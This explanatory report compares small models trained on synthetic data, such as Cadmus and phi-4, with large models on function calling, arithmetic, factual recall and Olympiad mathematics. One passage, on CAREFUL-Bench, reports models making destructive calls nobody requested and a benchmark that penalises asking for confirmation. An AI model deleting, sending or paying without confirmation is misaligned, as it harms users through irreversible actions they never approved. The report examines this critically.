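Comparisons with recent large models are scarce. On BFCL's second version, *State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* (2025) reports 55.1% for its own 2.5-billion-parameter model, 74.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 77.3% for Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen3-Coder-30B scored 76.6%, 21.5 points more than the small model, while using only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. The number of parameters used per token determines most of the running cost, and here it is close to the small model's 2.5 billion. Anthropic has since replaced Claude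 Sonnet 4.5 with stronger models, so the gap between the small model and the best large models may now be wider.

A smaller model can still outperform larger ones if its training data better matches the task. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026) describes fine-tuning several pretrained models on simulated conversations written by open models. Their BFCL scores rose by 6 to 25 points, and the best results exceeded those of DeepSeek and a frontier Gemini model. This repeated the 2024 pattern on the harder task, once researchers had generated training data for it.

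A high score on these conversations does not mean that a model is safe to use. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) examined how BFCL checks them. BFCL compares the final state of a simulated service, such as a file system or travel agency, with the state that a reference solution leaves behind. It does not penalize unnecessary calls if the final state is right. A model that asks for permission before deleting a file fails the turn, because the simulated user follows a script and never answers. In the basic category, 322 of the 734 reference turns take an action that is hard to reverse, such as deleting, sending or paying for something, without confirmation.

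When Kovalenko and Redchych rescored 11 open models with penalties for unnecessary and unsafe calls, the ranking hardly changed, but the leading model lost 14.5 points for destructive calls nobody had requested. In earlier work, they trained a model to ask for confirmation, and its BFCL multi-turn score fell by about 1.5 points. A developer who used BFCL's check as a validator would therefore filter out some of the behaviour users want.

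### Cadmus and GPT-5

Cadmus is a much stricter example of training on validated synthetic data. In *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation*, Webb and Ramapuram (2026) trained a 280-million-parameter model from scratch on 80 million short programs, with no natural language, for less than $200 in compute.

The programs are written in a language with 65 instructions, in which operators follow the numbers they apply to. For example, "34+7=" adds 3 and 4, then checks whether the result equals 7. A script generates programs by filling in random templates, and a virtual machine runs each one to check whether its result is true. Only programs with true results enter the training data, so "34+8=" is excluded, but the same program with a "not" at the end is allowed. Every possible sequence of instructions runs without crashing, so no program fails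 validation because of its form.

In one test, a program computed two numbers between −20 and 20, and the model had to supply the correct comparison sign. Cadmus was right every time and needed only one token of output. GPT-5, given a written description of the language and up to 2,000 tokens of output, was right 95% of the time.

Webb and Ramapuram then changed the meanings of the symbols so that, for instance, "9" stood for 6. GPT-5 could no longer give useful answers within 2,000 tokens, even though its instructions defined every symbol. They conclude that it relied on the symbols' usual meanings. The change would not affect a model trained from scratch on the new symbols, because they would have no prior meaning to it. But Cadmus could not have adapted to the change from instructions, because it cannot read them.

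The comparison is between Cadmus, which trained on millions of these programs, and GPT-5, which had only a description. It does not show that Cadmus is better at arithmetic in general. For equal numbers outside its training range, Cadmus's accuracy averaged 46%. The rule for equality is the same for all integers, but Cadmus had learned it reliably only for the values in its data. Testing GPT-5 on those larger numbers would show how much of Cadmus's advantage depends on the range.

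### Strong reasoning and weak recall in phi-4

Microsoft's phi-4, released in December 2024, has 14 billion parameters and was trained from scratch on a broader mixture. Synthetic text made up 40% of its pretraining tokens and rewritten web pages another 15%. The rest was code (20%, some of it synthetic), ordinary web text (15%), and material such as books and academic papers (10%).

The phi-4 team validated only part of their training data. They ran synthetic code against tests, and for questions without reliable answers they used the answer that a model gave most often. They dropped questions as too easy if all the answers agreed and as too hard if none did. The comparison here is with GPT-4o, a much larger model and one of phi-4's teachers.

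| Test | phi-4 | Qwen 2.5 14B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 56.1 | 42.9 | 50.6 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 80.4 | 75.6 | 74.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 82.6 | 72.1 | 90.6 |
| Following detailed instructions (IFEval) | 63.0 | 78.7 | 84.8 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 3.0 | 5.4 | 39.4 |

A student model can surpass its teacher in mathematics because selecting the training data removes many of the teacher's mistakes. Besides synthetic data, phi-4 learned from a great deal of human writing. Leaked test questions are an unlikely explanation for its mathematics results, since it also beat much larger models on competitions held in November 2024, after the team had finished collecting data.

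The middle column helps separate the effects of size and data. Qwen 2.5 14B, which is the same size as phi-4, also did very badly on factual questions, so most of phi-4's gap to GPT-4o on those questions probably comes from size. Phi-4's score may also reflect some caution, because its last training stages included examples meant to discourage invented answers. But Qwen followed instructions much better than phi-4, so size cannot explain phi-4's weakness at following instructions.

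Abdin and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model only on synthetic data, repeating each source more than 20 times, and compared it with the earlier phi-3-medium, which was trained on web text as well. The synthetic-only model scored 12.1 points higher in programming and 4.9 points higher on MATH, but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. When rewritten web pages replaced half of the data, the TriviaQA deficit shrank to 7.7 points. They also report that models trained only on synthetic data produced more false statements. These findings led them to include web text in phi-4's training data, although mixtures with more synthetic text did slightly better on average.

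Developers of later small models have tried different ways to make up for missing facts. Qwen3-0.6B was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, compared with 10 trillion for phi-4. The SYNTH students were trained to decline questions they could not answer, but did not do so reliably, and S3-R1 looks facts up in documents. Searching seems the most promising of these for a small model because the facts do not have to fit into its parameters, but it still has to search at the right times and with the right queries.

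### General-purpose models at the Mathematical Olympiad

In 2024, specialised systems still led at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind combined AlphaGeometry2 with AlphaProof, which writes formal proofs, and scored 28 out of 42, a silver-medal result. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the computation took two to three days.

A year later, an advanced version of Gemini scored 35 points, enough for gold (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). It solved five of the six problems, which were not limited to geometry, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the 4.5-hour limit. OpenAI also reported 35 points from a general-purpose model without tools or internet access (*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*). The organisers certified Google's result, but OpenAI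 had not officially entered (Axios, 2025, *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete*).

In July 2026, RedNote's dots-note-3.0 scored a perfect 42 at the maths Olympiad. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) describes it as the lightest of three models in its family, but it may not be small by the definitions used here. GMA's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* reports that Huawei's Celia also scored 42, as did seven of the 666 human contestants. Deedy Das, an investor, then gave the same problems to four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that each scored 42.

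These results end the specialised systems' lead in accuracy but do not show which approach is more efficient. Gemini explored several solutions in parallel, and its developers gave it a collection of good solutions and some general hints. In 2025, the organisers could not confirm how much computing power the AI models had used or whether people had intervened, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*. Nobody has published the cost per proof for AlphaGeometry2 and a recent general-purpose model on the same geometry problems.

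### Why a narrow lead can lapse

A company that can generate a million checked examples for a small model can also add them to a large model's training data. Salesforce published 60,000 of its function-calling examples, so competitors could use them directly. Google further trained its 2025 Olympiad model on problem-solving and theorem-proving data.

A large model can also improve at a task without being trained on it specifically, as its general reasoning improves. The small student model does not change until someone retrains it, and if its data generator cannot express a task, the generator needs new rules first. The benchmark may also change, as BFCL did when it added longer conversations.

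A small model is most likely to keep its lead over larger models on a narrow task with exact rules. Cadmus scores 100% on comparisons within its training range, so a better general model could only match it there, and would probably still cost more to run. On open-ended tasks, none of these small models is close to perfect, so a larger model has much more room to overtake them.

The table marks which students were trained from scratch. The comparisons date from different years and are not a ranking.

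| Student | Parameters | Trained from scratch | Training data | Result against another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | 151 million | Yes | Synthetic only | Ahead of general models in 2024, with a symbolic engine |
| Cadmus | 280 million | Yes | Synthetic only | Ahead of GPT-5 within its training range |
| Largest dense SYNTH student | 594 million | Yes | Synthetic only | Ahead of Qwen3-0.6B on seed subjects, behind on broad knowledge |
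| phi-4 | 14 billion | Yes | Synthetic and human-written | Ahead of GPT-4o in science and mathematics, behind on facts and instructions |
| xLAM-7B | 7 billion | No | Synthetic, after pretraining | Ahead of GPT-4o on single-turn calls in 2024 |
| Zero-to-CAD student | 2 billion | No | Synthetic, after pretraining | Slightly closer shapes than GPT-5.2, but fewer working programs |

### What a small student still offers

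A small student model is still useful after larger models overtake it if it is good enough for the job. It can run on a phone or a company's own computers, so private data can stay there. The developer also decides when the model changes, which makes results easier to reproduce than with a hosted model that its provider may update or withdraw.

Developers have the most control over the content of training data when a script writes it. Webb and Ramapuram know exactly which numbers and instructions Cadmus trained on, so they can tell whether a test falls outside its training data. Developers who use a large model as the teacher give up some of this control, and may not be able to use the best model. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* lists cost, data security and providers' restrictions on training with their models' outputs as common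 obstacles.

The disadvantages are clearest when users depart from the expected task. GPT-5 can try to write code in a new programming language from a description, while Cadmus needs new training data. A function-calling student may handle single requests well but fail to use earlier turns of a conversation correctly. A student trained without web text will lack many rare facts.

Whether the savings justify these losses depends on how much the model is used. Suppose a student costs $200 to train and 0.01 cents per answer, while a large model costs 1 cent per answer. The student saves 0.99 cents per answer and recovers its training cost after about 20,000 answers. If the student fails on 30% of requests and the developer sends those to the large model, the average saving drops to 0.69 cents, and breaking even takes about 29,000 answers. At the same failure rate, if generating the data and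 training the student cost $20,000 instead, breaking even would take about 2.9 million answers.

This arrangement also needs a way to detect failures while the system is in use. If a function call returns an error, a program can pass the request to the larger model. But a call that deletes the wrong file runs without an error, so the request would not reach the larger model.
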